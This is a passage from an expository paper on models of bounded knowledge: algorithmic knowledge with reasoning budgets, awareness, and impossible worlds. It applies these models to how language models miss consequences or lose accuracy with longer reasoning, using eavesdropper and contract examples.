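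The algorithm belongs in the local state because an agent can have a correct procedure available without knowing to use it. For any sentence, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right answer, and anyone can run both programs, but the agent lacks a way to tell which one to use. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference between data and algorithm with blackjack, where an expert and a novice can see the same cards and draw different conclusions. For a language model, the natural division is to treat the prompt as the data ℓ, and the weights, sampling settings and token limit as the algorithm A. But the division can be ambiguous. Halpern and colleagues note that a decryption key could count as data or as part of the decryption procedure, and the same is true of an instruction to "check each step" in a prompt.

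Explicit knowledge need not be closed under deduction, since A can answer "yes" to p and to "if p then q" but "don't know" to q. With no restrictions on A, explicit knowledge has no interesting logical properties of its own. However, because A's answer depends only on the agent's local state, an agent that explicitly knows φ also implicitly knows that it explicitly knows φ.

### What soundness adds

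A knowledge algorithm is sound if it answers "yes" only when Kφ holds and "no" only when Kφ fails. Then Xφ implies Kφ, and Kφ implies φ, so whatever the agent explicitly knows is true. The agent therefore can never explicitly know both a sentence and its negation. Without soundness, X describes belief, which may be mistaken.

Soundness is a weak requirement, since an algorithm that always answers "don't know" is sound. If a sound algorithm is also complete, meaning that it always gives a definite answer, then X and K coincide and the agent is logically omniscient again. A sound agent therefore differs from an omniscient one only in its "don't know" answers. Some of these are hard to avoid, because unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can decide correctly, for every pair of sentences in propositional logic, whether one follows from the other. Halpern and colleagues cite a method by Hector Levesque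 that is fast and sound for sentences in a standard form, but sometimes has to answer "don't know".

Language models are not sound in this sense. In the middle of a proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", and so gave a false "yes" to the question of whether A15 follows from that disjunction.

### Rules in place of a program

One way to specify the algorithm is to describe the agent's reasoning as a set of inference rules. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, gave a robot some initial beliefs and a deduction process that may derive only some of their consequences. This is a special case of algorithmic knowledge, in which ℓ contains the initial beliefs and A checks whether the rules derive φ from them.

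Such an agent misses whatever its rules cannot reach, but it misses nothing else. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, makes this precise by turning each rule into an axiom. A rule that leads from t₁, …, tₙ to t becomes

(Xt₁ ∧ … ∧ Xtₙ) ⇒ Xt

If the agent has the rule "from p and 'if p then q', infer q", its explicit knowledge is closed under implication, as in the partition model. Its ignorance then has to come from missing rules. This poorly describes a language model that applies a rule correctly in short problems but fails to apply it in long ones.

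The description suits an eavesdropper on encrypted messages much better. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave the standard account in 1983. Their eavesdropper can split a joined message into its parts and can open an encrypted message if it has the right key, but it has no other way to break encryption. Write {m}ₖ for the message m in a form that only key k opens. The rules are then:

- from receiving a message, infer having it
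- from having two messages joined together, infer having each of them
- from having {m}ₖ and k, infer having m

In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) model this eavesdropper as a knowledge algorithm. It searches the intercepted messages for keys, then repeats the search using the keys it has found until it finds no new ones. It then takes every message apart with those keys, and answers "yes" if it finds m and "don't know" if it doesn't. They prove that it answers "yes" exactly when the rules lead to m, and that these answers are always correct.

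In their logic, an eavesdropper "has" m if m is part of any message it intercepted, encrypted or not. It therefore implicitly knows that it has m as soon as it intercepts {m}ₖ, even without the key. If secrecy meant a lack of implicit knowledge, no encrypted message would stay secret once intercepted. A useful definition of secrecy has to require that the eavesdropper lack explicit knowledge.

The Dolev-Yao rules can also understate what an eavesdropper knows. Halpern and Pucella describe a protocol that sends a secret key one bit at a time. Anyone listening could assemble the key from the bits, but none of the rules covers that step. Modeling such an eavesdropper requires a different algorithm that checks for this pattern.

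### Counting the steps

The original model says nothing about how long A takes within a single round of activity, and splits longer computations across successive states. Halpern and colleagues point out that this covers "step-logics", in which an agent can draw one inference at each moment and knows only what it has derived so far. The same idea gives a definition with an explicit budget. Let A_b be the algorithm when it may take at most b steps, and let I be an information set. The smallest budget at which φ becomes known from I is

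b*(φ, I) = min {b : A_b(φ, I) = "yes"}

If no budget produces a "yes", b* is infinite. For a language model, b could be the number of reasoning tokens, which the experimenter sets here. How a model that chooses its own budget decides whether more reasoning is worthwhile is a separate problem.

Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts {m}₁, {key 1}₂, {key 2}₃ and, unencrypted, key 3. The message m is one of ten equally likely words. The eavesdropper can take a sure $50 or name a word and get $100 if it is right. A blind guess is worth $10 on average. Each decryption takes one step, and reading takes none.

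| Budget | What the last step opens | Explicit knowledge of m | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key 2 | no | the $50 |
| 2 | key 1 | no | the $50 |
| 3 | m | yes | names the word |

So b*(m, I) = 3. Now let I′ be I with key 1 added in plain text. In the Dolev-Yao model an encrypted message has only one possible content, so key 1 already follows from I, and I and I′ are logically equivalent. But b*(m, I′) = 1, because the eavesdropper can now open {m}₁ directly.

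With a budget of no steps, the eavesdropper takes the $50 after both I and I′. With one or two steps, it takes the $50 after I but names the word after I′. With three or more, it recognises that I and I′ are equivalent and names the word after both. The budgeted model therefore predicts different choices after I and I′ only at one or two steps, while the partition model allows no difference at any budget.

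The example assumes that the eavesdropper never wastes a step. If it had also intercepted a hundred irrelevant messages that it could open, it might open those first. The length of the shortest derivation is therefore only a lower bound on b*.

### Answers that vary from run to run

A language model usually samples its answers, so A may give "yes" in one run and "don't know" in the next, with the same prompt and budget. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) treat the random choices as another input, a sequence of coin tosses v, so that A(φ, ℓ, v) has a single value. The probability that the agent explicitly knows φ is the probability of drawing a v for which A answers "yes". In a language model, v would be the random numbers that select each token. Because the agent does not know which v it will draw, explicitly knowing φ no longer guarantees implicitly knowing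 it.

Randomized algorithms can still be sound. For example, an eavesdropper that tries r keys at random answers "yes" only if it has opened the message. But guessing hardly helps it. If the intercepted messages use K of the N possible keys, and K is less than half of N, the chance that guessing opens anything new is below 1 − e^(−2rK/N). For ten keys out of 2¹²⁸ and a trillion guesses, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶.

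For algorithms that do make mistakes, soundness becomes a matter of degree. An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for φ if it answers "yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers is (1, ½)-reliable, because it always answers "yes" for a prime and does so at most half the time for other numbers. For algorithms that always answer "yes" or "no", Halpern and Pucella prove that a "yes" carries evidence for φ of at least

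α / (α + β)

on a scale from 0 to 1. One run of Rabin's test gives at least 2/3. Ten independent runs that all end in "yes" give more than 0.999, because β falls to 1/1,024.

The probability that φ is true depends on how likely φ was beforehand as well as on the evidence. For example, a "yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm raises a prior probability of 1% to about 91%. But if the agent can see the number it is testing, that number is prime either in every logically possible state or in none, so the test adds no information in the standard model. Halpern and Pucella avoid this problem by letting the agent consider states in which a prime number is not prime, as impossible-worlds models do.

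When answers are sampled, defining b* also requires a threshold. An experimenter might count φ as known at the smallest budget where the probability of "yes" is at least 90%. The threshold is a convention, so we should be suspicious of results that depend heavily on it.

### The lookup table

Algorithmic knowledge can fit any data if the observer is free to choose the agent's algorithm, A, after seeing the data. The observer can record the agent's answer to every question asked at every budget, and let A be the table of those answers. The table reproduces the data but predicts nothing about the next question. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that for any finite set of sentences, however incoherent, some algorithmic knowledge structure has an agent that knows exactly those sentences.

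They also argue that anyone who uses such a structure must explain where its algorithm comes from. The eavesdropper's algorithm has a good explanation, because Dolev and Yao specified the eavesdropper's abilities in advance. A language model does run an algorithm, and anyone with the weights can run it too. But running it is just asking the model the question again, and does not give the observer a theory of what the model will get right.

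The theory has to come from restrictions on A:

| Restriction | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The agent answers "yes" only to what follows from its information | It reliably bets, at very long odds, on a sentence that does not follow |
| More budget never loses knowledge | If A_b answers "yes", so does every A_c with c > b | It reliably acts on a sentence at one budget and reliably fails to at a larger one |
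| Respect for negation | The agent answers "yes" to φ exactly when it answers "no" to "not φ" | It accepts both a sentence and its negation |
| A fixed rule set | The agent knows what its rules can derive within the budget, and nothing more | It knows a sentence at a budget smaller than the shortest derivation, or stops knowing one after receiving extra information |

Soundness is hard to refute with a single bet, because an agent that is merely confident will also accept good odds. Long odds and repeated runs make mere confidence a less plausible explanation.

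The rule set is the most informative restriction if the observer states it before collecting data. A rule such as "open any message whose key you have" applies to every message and every key, so success in one case predicts success in others. An observer who writes the rules afterwards can add a separate one for each recorded answer, which makes the rule set little more than a lookup table.

Even then some patterns remain impossible. Pucella points out that explicit knowledge built on rules never shrinks when the agent makes new observations, because every old derivation is still available. There is also a limit on how much a hint can help. If an agent always finds the shortest derivation, then

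b*(ψ, I) ≤ b*(φ, I) + b*(ψ, I ∪ {φ})

because it can derive φ first and then continue from there. In the eavesdropper's case, reaching key 1 takes two steps and going from key 1 to m takes one, which together make the three steps that m needs. Suppose that a language model could derive a lemma in 500 tokens, and could prove the theorem in another 500 when someone supplied the lemma, but could not prove the theorem alone in 5,000. No set of rules with an efficient search would explain this. The model might have every step it needs and not see that the lemma is worth deriving.

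### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Several groups have measured how answers change with reasoning length, which bears directly on the restriction that a larger budget never loses knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3% to 5% on one benchmark when its effort went from low to medium. It gained nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled in length.

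These flat results are compatible with the budgeted model. If a fact is neither in the prompt nor in anything the language model learned, no derivation leads to it, so b* is infinite. The budgeted model also fits the gains from raising very small budgets. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6% on short factual questions when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short.

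Other results in the study fit less well. For several models, including GPT-5 mini, longer reasoning led to more hallucinations, which are made-up answers presented as fact. A sound agent with no derivation would have kept answering "don't know". These models became more likely to answer "yes" without gaining knowledge, so any estimate of β has to be reported with the reasoning budget at which it was measured.

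Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report the clearest losses in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They told models, for instance, "You have an apple and an orange", added up to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of Python code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. They either requested a particular amount of reasoning or let each model decide how much to do. When the model decided, they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

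In both set-ups, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time on the problems with mathematical distractions when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. OpenAI's o3 held fairly steady on this task when the experimenters set the amount of reasoning, and it improved with the Python distractions. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning hurt performance on deduction puzzles with many interlocking clues, but not on standard arithmetic problems.

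Claude Opus 4's decline under requested budgets is better evidence that extra reasoning can make a model lose knowledge than R1's fall from 70% to 30%. R1 chose how long to reason, and its long answers may have been the ones that went wrong early. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) repeats this explanation from Muennighoff and colleagues, who suggest that a model that starts well finishes quickly, while one that makes an early mistake spends many tokens trying to recover. R1's fall could therefore occur even if extra budget never made it lose any knowledge. When the budget is requested, the average can fall only if the chance of a correct answer fell on at least some questions. However, the requests also changed the wording of the prompt (from "don't think" up to "ultrathink"), and models followed them only loosely. Cutting off the same line of reasoning at different points would avoid both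 problems.

The reasoning shows models losing knowledge. Gema and colleagues describe models that focused on the distractions, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and answered wrongly. *Thinking Long, but Short* reports a similar finding by Marjanović and colleagues, in which a model sometimes reached the correct answer, then abandoned it and followed a longer path to a wrong one. The paper describes a general pattern in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then becomes unstable and falls.

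Irrelevant sentences could also make a rule-based agent with a small budget do worse, because it might waste steps on them. But it would then answer "don't know", and a larger budget would solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 instead gave wrong answers, and more reasoning made them more common, which a shortage of steps cannot explain. The size of the effect may have changed since, because Gema and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and reasoning made the newer GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent on equivalent questions.

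A system built around a model can guarantee that increasing the budget never removes knowledge, even if the model alone cannot. If a program stores every conclusion that comes with a checked proof, and the system answers from that store, further computation can only add to what the system knows. A sentence known at b* then stays known at every larger budget. Without such a store, b* is only the first budget that works, so an experimenter has to test larger budgets too before treating the sentence as known.

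## What does awareness add to computation?

More computation doesn't help an agent that never thinks of the idea the answer depends on. A buyer may miss a consequence of a contract because they lacked time to work it out or because they never thought of a lawsuit. A knowledge algorithm can return "don't know" in both cases. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Most later work on awareness starts from the full version of the paper, published in 1988.

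Their model, an awareness structure, adds one component to the standard one. At each state ω the agent has an awareness set Aw(ω), which contains the sentences it can consider, whether or not it thinks them true. The agent explicitly knows φ at ω when two conditions hold:

φ is true throughout P(ω), and φ ∈ Aw(ω)

The first condition alone is implicit knowledge, so explicit knowledge is the part of implicit knowledge that lies inside the awareness set.

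Awareness can therefore only take knowledge away. If the agent considers at least one state possible, everything it explicitly knows is true in that state, so it cannot explicitly know both a sentence and its negation. Halpern and Pucella note that this restriction disappears if the agent may consider no state possible. Every sentence then counts as implicitly known, so the agent's explicit knowledge can be any set of sentences. If the agent must consider at least one state possible, an awareness structure can describe a language model that misses a consequence, but not one that accepts both a statement and its negation, as Qwen3.8-27B often did.

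### Lacking a concept and missing a consequence

Fagin and Halpern put no restrictions on the awareness set. Economists usually generate the set from a vocabulary, a list of atomic sentences such as "there is a lawsuit". The agent is then aware of exactly the sentences it can build from the list, so if it is aware of φ, it is also aware of "not φ".

Within its vocabulary, such an agent is still deductively closed. If it explicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ", it implicitly knows ψ, because implicit knowledge is deductively closed. It is also aware of ψ, because every atomic sentence in ψ occurs in "if φ then ψ", so it knows ψ explicitly. It also knows every logical truth that its vocabulary can express. Gaps in vocabulary therefore cannot explain the failures in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-writing task, where the premises and goals contained all the atomic sentences that a proof needed.

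An arbitrary awareness set can leave out a sentence because the agent has not worked it out, although the agent understands every word of it. The set could even contain "φ and ψ" but not "ψ and φ" (Schipper, 2014, *Awareness*). That might suit someone who reads search results from the top and stops at the first good one. But because an arbitrary set can describe any pattern of missed consequences, it doesn't predict which ones the agent will miss.

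Halpern and Pucella consider such sets useful when the algorithm is unknown and unimportant. Suppose Alice wants to know the probability that an eavesdropper has decrypted her message. She can include some states in which the eavesdropper is aware of the content and some in which it is not, and assign each group a probability, without a theory of how the eavesdropper breaks codes. An observer who wants to predict a language model's mistakes, however, does need a theory of how the model produces its answers.

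An observer can work out an agent's whole awareness set from its explicit knowledge if the set is defined by a vocabulary, because the agent is then aware of φ exactly when it explicitly knows "φ or not φ". This is not always possible if the set is arbitrary. An agent that does not implicitly know φ will not explicitly know it either, whether or not φ is in the set, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent ever considered φ.

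### Two gates

Halpern and Pucella combine awareness with computation by running two procedures in turn. The first checks whether the agent is aware of φ. If it is, the second checks whether φ is true in every state the agent considers possible. Their second procedure always finishes with the right answer. Replacing it with the budgeted algorithm A_b gives an agent that can fail to know φ either because it is unaware of φ or because the computation fails. The two procedures together are themselves a knowledge algorithm, so the combination describes no new patterns of knowledge, but it does separate two causes of "don't know" that respond to different interventions.

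The awareness gate needs one change before it can apply to a prompted model. A question about φ contains φ, so asking it makes the model aware of φ, and the gate would be open for everything an experimenter asked about.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give an example of what Fagin and Halpern's original definition of explicit knowledge leaves out. A geometry exam asks two students whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the facts that the proof requires, but one does not think of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. This student implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because it follows from what the student has learned, and is aware of the proposition, because the question states it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, the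 student therefore knows the answer explicitly, even though the student cannot derive it.

In Kubono and Tojo's logic, an agent also confuses two states if they differ only in atomic sentences of which it is unaware. The student cannot distinguish the actual state from a second state in which an intermediate step of the proof is false, or the second state from a third in which the angle is not 30 degrees. The student therefore has to treat the third state as possible, and does not know that the angle is 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge now depends on awareness of the steps as well as the conclusion. Kubono and Tojo set aside limits on search, such as those of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate, so their logic refines the awareness requirement but not the computation requirement.

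The same idea works for derivations. Let V be the agent's current vocabulary, and let b*(φ, I, V) be the smallest budget at which it can derive φ from I using only sentences in V. The awareness gate is closed if V allows no such derivation but a larger vocabulary would. The computation gate is closed if b*(φ, I, V) is finite but exceeds the agent's budget. If the awareness gate is closed, we test the computation gate with the missing concepts added to V, so both gates can be closed at once.

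The eavesdropper can again take a sure $50 or try to name the secret word m. It has intercepted {m}₁, {key 1}₂ and {key 2}₃, but this time nobody has sent key 3 openly. It has also intercepted a harmless-looking letter that is an acrostic, with the first letters of its lines spelling key 3. Reading the first letters takes one step, and so does opening each of the three encrypted messages, so reaching m takes four. Whether a string opens a message depends only on the string and the message, so m follows from what the eavesdropper already has.

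| Thinks of acrostics | Budget | Choice | Choice after a mention of acrostics | Choice if the budget rises to 10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 4 | the $50 | names the word | the $50 |
| yes | 3 | the $50 | the $50 | names the word |
| no | 3 | the $50 | the $50 | the $50 |

The eavesdropper starts with the same choice in every row. Only the awareness gate is closed in the top row, and only the computation gate is closed in the middle row. Both are closed in the bottom row, so the eavesdropper needs both the mention and the larger budget.

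### What a mention should do

An experimenter can mention a concept without asserting anything about it by adding a sentence such as "the letter is an acrostic or it is not". This sentence is true in every consistent state, so the information set with it is logically equivalent to the one without it, and the partition model predicts the same choices for both. In the two-gate model, the sentence adds "acrostic" to V. If the awareness gate was the only one closed, this makes new consequences available.

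If the computation gate was the only one closed, mentioning the concept should have almost no effect. When an agent always finds the shortest derivation, a hint cannot save it more steps than it would need to derive the hint. An agent that already has the concept can derive "it is an acrostic or it is not" in about one step, so the mention saves it about one step at most. If an agent that searches this efficiently was hundreds of steps short of a conclusion and the mention lets it reach that conclusion, the awareness gate must have been closed.

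Unlike a mention, an assertion can bypass both gates. Once someone tells the eavesdropper key 1, it needs only one step and no acrostic, so it names the word in all three rows. If the choice changes after the assertion but not after the mention, an experimenter can conclude that opening the awareness gate was not enough.

An agent can fail to think of a concept that it learned in training. Dekel and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call a doctor of fifty years earlier unaware of AIDS. They mean that the doctor did not foresee such a disease. If asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. A language model may define an acrostic correctly when asked and still not think of one when it reads a letter, so a vocabulary test would not show whether the awareness gate is open.

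### When a mention only shortens the search

Few agents always find the shortest derivation. Mentioning the right idea may simply lead an agent to try it sooner, which can help it reach a conclusion even if the agent was already aware of the idea.

Devanur and Fortnow (2016), in *A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making*, define an agent's unawareness of something as the time the agent needs to generate it in a given context, with access to an environment that includes the agent's memory. Someone thinking of American presidents is likely to come up with Lincoln long before James Garfield, but reading Garfield's name removes the difference. Awareness in this theory is a matter of degree, and both gates are searches. Devanur and Fortnow also give a version based on a universal search procedure, which would eventually generate any string, so in that version no concept is wholly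 out of reach.

Awareness and computation are even harder to separate in language models, because a model's reasoning can introduce concepts that the prompt did not. Suppose the idea of an acrostic has a 1% chance of coming up in each 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It would then come up within 10,000 tokens in about 10% of runs, and within 100,000 tokens in about 63%. A larger token budget therefore makes the model more likely to become aware of acrostics, but whether it does in a given run depends on chance.

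An experimenter can separate the two explanations by testing a range of budgets with and without the mention. If the mention only shortens the search, some larger budget should produce the same success without it. If the awareness gate is closed, success without the mention should stay near chance at every budget. The experiment can only show that the gate is closed up to the largest budget tested, because a model that needs a million tokens to think of acrostics will look unaware of them at 50,000.

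Mentioning a concept can also affect a model's choices without involving either gate. People rarely bring up acrostics for no reason, so a model may take the mention as evidence that the letter contains one. An experimenter can weaken this inference by drawing the concept at random from a long list and telling the model so. Extra sentences can distract a model, as they did in Gema and colleagues' counting problems, so the comparison prompt should mention an unrelated concept at similar length.

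The changed choice may not show what the model knew before the mention. Some authors describe implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware. Schipper objects that becoming aware may change the agent's state of mind, so what it then knows explicitly may not match what it knew implicitly before. A successful mention therefore shows what the model can work out in the new conversation. To conclude anything about the old one, the experimenter must assume that the mention only enlarged the vocabulary.

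### Why standard states leave no room for unawareness

Vocabularies and awareness sets would be unnecessary if ordinary sets of states could represent unawareness. Dekel and colleagues proved that they cannot, given some plausible assumptions. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of the event E, and let ¬ stand for the complement of an event. They assume:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
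- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection it is unaware of U(E), and by plausibility it does not know that it does not know U(E). But KU introspection makes "the agent does not know U(E)" true in every state, so as an event it is Ω. The agent therefore does not know Ω:

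U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

In any model built from a function P, partitional or not, the agent always knows Ω. So U(E) is empty, and the agent is aware of everything.

In state c of the Sherlock Holmes story, nobody broke in. Watson does not know that a man broke in, does not know that he does not know this, and so on at every further level, so it seems natural to call him unaware of the burglar. This happens only in c, so "Watson is unaware of the burglar" is the event {c}. Watson always knows that he does not know {c}, which means he is aware of that event. He is therefore aware of being unaware of the burglar, which makes no sense.

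Giving up the assumption that the agent knows Ω does not help much. Dekel and colleagues construct an example without it in which all three axioms hold and the agent is unaware of some events but not others. But in that example the agent can be aware of a sentence φ without knowing even "φ implies φ". If an agent must know this obvious truth whenever it is aware of φ, then an agent that is unaware of even one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. The extra step in the proof is that "φ implies φ" is true in every state, so an agent that does not know Ω cannot be aware of any φ.

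The proof is sound, but its assumptions remain in dispute. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unawareness violates the requirement that the agent always know Ω, so this requirement cannot count against standard state spaces. Rathke proposes a weaker one that leaves room for unawareness. Any model that weakens the requirement must also give up either knowledge of the obvious truths or one of the three axioms, because the second result of Dekel and colleagues does not assume that the agent always knows Ω. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may be inadequate for only one of them. The theorem thus rules out a particular notion of unawareness, and a model of some other notion may not need more than a standard state space.

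The theorem does not apply to awareness structures because they do not satisfy event-sufficiency, the assumption that only the set of states where a sentence is true matters. "There is a lawsuit or there is not" and "there is an innovation or there is not" are both true in every state, but the agent may be aware of only one of them.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, still use events but have more than one state space. In Schipper's later work on this approach, each space has its own vocabulary. A state in the richest space might specify whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation, while its counterpart in a poorer space specifies only whether there is an innovation. An agent unaware of lawsuits reasons in the poorer space, where "there is a lawsuit" is neither true nor false.

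*Unawareness of Theorems* uses several state spaces to model an agent that is otherwise rational but makes mistakes because it is unaware of a theorem. This case falls between lacking awareness and lacking computation. A student may understand every concept in the exterior-angle rule without ever having considered the rule. Asking whether the rule is true would bring it to the student's attention without saying that it is true, so the student would still have to prove it.

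### Telling unawareness from a probability of zero

A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit and a buyer who is certain there will be none may both ignore a clause about lawsuits. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) shows how it can be possible to distinguish them by their choices. In its model, an agent has a separate preference ranking for each vocabulary. An act specifies payoffs in every state space, and the agent responds only to the payoffs in the space it is using.

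Call an event null if changing the payoffs inside it never affects the agent's preferences. For an agent that gives a lawsuit probability zero, "lawsuit" is null but "no lawsuit" is not. For an agent unaware of lawsuits, both are null. Schipper illustrates this with three contracts for buying a firm, whose payoffs to the buyer are:

| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | As seen by a buyer unaware of lawsuits |
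|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2: the seller bears it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: the seller bears it, and the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose the buyer gives a lawsuit probability q and cares only about expected money. The contracts are then worth 100 − 20q, 100 and 80 + 20q. The buyer is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 only if q = 0, and between 2 and 3 only if q = 1, so no probability explains indifference between all three, but unawareness does.

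This inference assumes that the buyer maximises expected utility within its vocabulary, and Schipper acknowledges that it would be better to test that assumption together with unawareness. The assumption matters because failing to complete a computation can also produce indifference. If the contracts defined their payoffs by formulas that the buyer could not evaluate in time, it might have no preference between them even while thinking about lawsuits.

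Offering the contracts can also remove the unawareness that the experimenter wants to measure. Schipper describes an agent that prefers contract f to g and g to h, but then picks h over f because something in h brings a new event to mind. When offered f and g again, it picks g. The experimenter can tell from the reversal that the agent has become aware of something, but can't tell what.

This problem is worse for a prompted model, because a prompt cannot spell out contracts 1 and 3 without mentioning the lawsuit. An experimenter could bury the clause in a very long document, as in Schipper's story of a buyer who overlooks one. Indifference would then show that the clause had not affected the choice, but the model might have overlooked the clause rather than lacked the concept. Schipper's test therefore does not carry over well to events that the prompt has to name. The mention test avoids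 this difficulty because its bets need not refer to the missing concept. The eavesdropper chooses between $50 and naming a word, and neither option mentions acrostics. The experimenter still has to guess which concept is missing.

Language models are also easier to test than people because a person who has become aware of a concept cannot become unaware of it again. With a model, an experimenter can start four fresh conversations that mention neither lawsuits nor innovations, only lawsuits, only innovations, or both, and compare the model's choices across the four vocabularies.

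## What is an impossible world, and which ones should a model include?

An agent that has never thought of acrostics has no view about whether a letter is an acrostic. An agent guessing the 10,000th digit of √2, by contrast, has all ten digits in mind and treats each as possible, although nine of them contradict arithmetic. Models of awareness and algorithmic knowledge can represent that the guessing agent has no answer. Impossible-worlds models also represent what the agent considers possible, by adding the nine impossible cases to the set of states.

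Logicians usually call these states worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. Models of knowledge mostly use the second definition, and they need to include only the impossible worlds that an agent might fail to rule out.

### Hintikka's argument

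Jaakko Hintikka had analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds since 1962. The main objection was that the analysis made everyone logically omniscient, and Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, replied to it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows a sentence exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible.
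2. Some agents know a sentence without knowing one of its logical consequences.
3. A sentence is logically true exactly when it is true in every logically possible world.
4. Every world that an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Suppose an agent knows φ but not ψ, and ψ follows from φ. By claim 1, the agent considers some world possible in which φ is true and ψ is not. But "if φ then ψ" is a logical truth, so by claim 3 that world is not logically possible, which contradicts claim 4.

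One could deny claim 2 by arguing that a valid conclusion is already contained in its premises. Jago answers that mathematicians clearly learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hintikka kept claim 2 and gave up claim 4, because people who cannot follow every consequence of what they know must allow for options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Those who use awareness or algorithmic models give up claim 1 instead.

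Max Cresswell suggested a less radical kind of impossible world, in which words such as "and" and "not" have unusual meanings. Jago objects that first-year logic students can easily tell whether someone is using "and" in the ordinary way. If all impossible worlds were of Cresswell's kind, these students could rule them all out and would therefore know every logical truth, which they do not. So an impossible world has to break the laws of logic while the words keep their ordinary meanings. A formal model can represent such a world as a list of sentences.

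### A model with two worlds

Halpern and Pucella define an impossible-worlds structure as (W, W′, π, C). W is the set of logically possible worlds, and π gives the truth values of the atomic sentences in each of them. W′ is the set of worlds the agent considers possible, which may include impossible worlds, meaning worlds outside W. C lists the sentences that are true in each of these impossible worlds, and a list can contain both a sentence and its negation, or neither. The agent knows φ when φ is true in every world in W′.

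Let W contain only the actual world w, and let the agent also consider an impossible world v, where C(v) contains just "p" and "if p then q":

| Sentence | True in w | True in v | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| if p then q | yes | yes | yes |
| q | yes | no | no |

The agent knows both premises but not the conclusion, so its knowledge is not deductively closed. The logic stays classical, because Halpern and Pucella call a sentence valid if it is true in every world in W, regardless of whether it is true in v.

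*Impossible states at work* (Cozic, 2005) treats a deduction as a discovery that removes worlds. An agent that learns that φ implies ψ drops every world where φ is true and ψ is not. In the table, this removes v, so the agent then knows q.

The box with the hidden digit works in the same way. The agent considers ten worlds, one for each digit. The box holds $200 in nine of them and is empty in the world where the digit is 1. Suppose the agent chooses whichever option has the better worst outcome, a rule Cozic uses as an example. It takes the sure $190. If the prompt adds that f(1) = 200, the world with the empty box drops out and the agent takes the box, still without knowing the digit. The rule needs no adjustment for impossible worlds, because all it requires is a set of states and the payoffs in each. (An agent could also assign probabilities to the ten worlds.)

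Impossible worlds can also represent an agent that accepts both a sentence and its negation, as Qwen3.8-27B often did. Every world in W′ must then be impossible, because no possible world contains a contradiction. The observer can fit any finite set of answers by letting W′ contain a single impossible world where exactly the sentences the agent accepts are true. This model is the lookup table again, so an impossible-worlds model makes predictions only if something restricts which worlds it may include.

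### Worlds that go wrong at the third draw

Hintikka found a restriction in the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala. These models treat "everyone" and "someone" as instructions to draw people from an urn. In an ordinary world everyone is available at every draw, but in an impossible one the urn's contents can change between draws.

In an example adapted from Jago, there are two people, Ann and Bo. Ann knows them both, and Bo knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because the only person Bo knows is himself, and he doesn't know Ann. Checking this sentence takes three draws. If the urn holds only Bo at the third draw, whether Bo knows Ann is never checked, and the sentence counts as true. Sentences that need at most two draws, such as "someone knows everyone", keep their usual truth values, so an agent that can follow only two draws cannot distinguish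 this world from an ordinary one.

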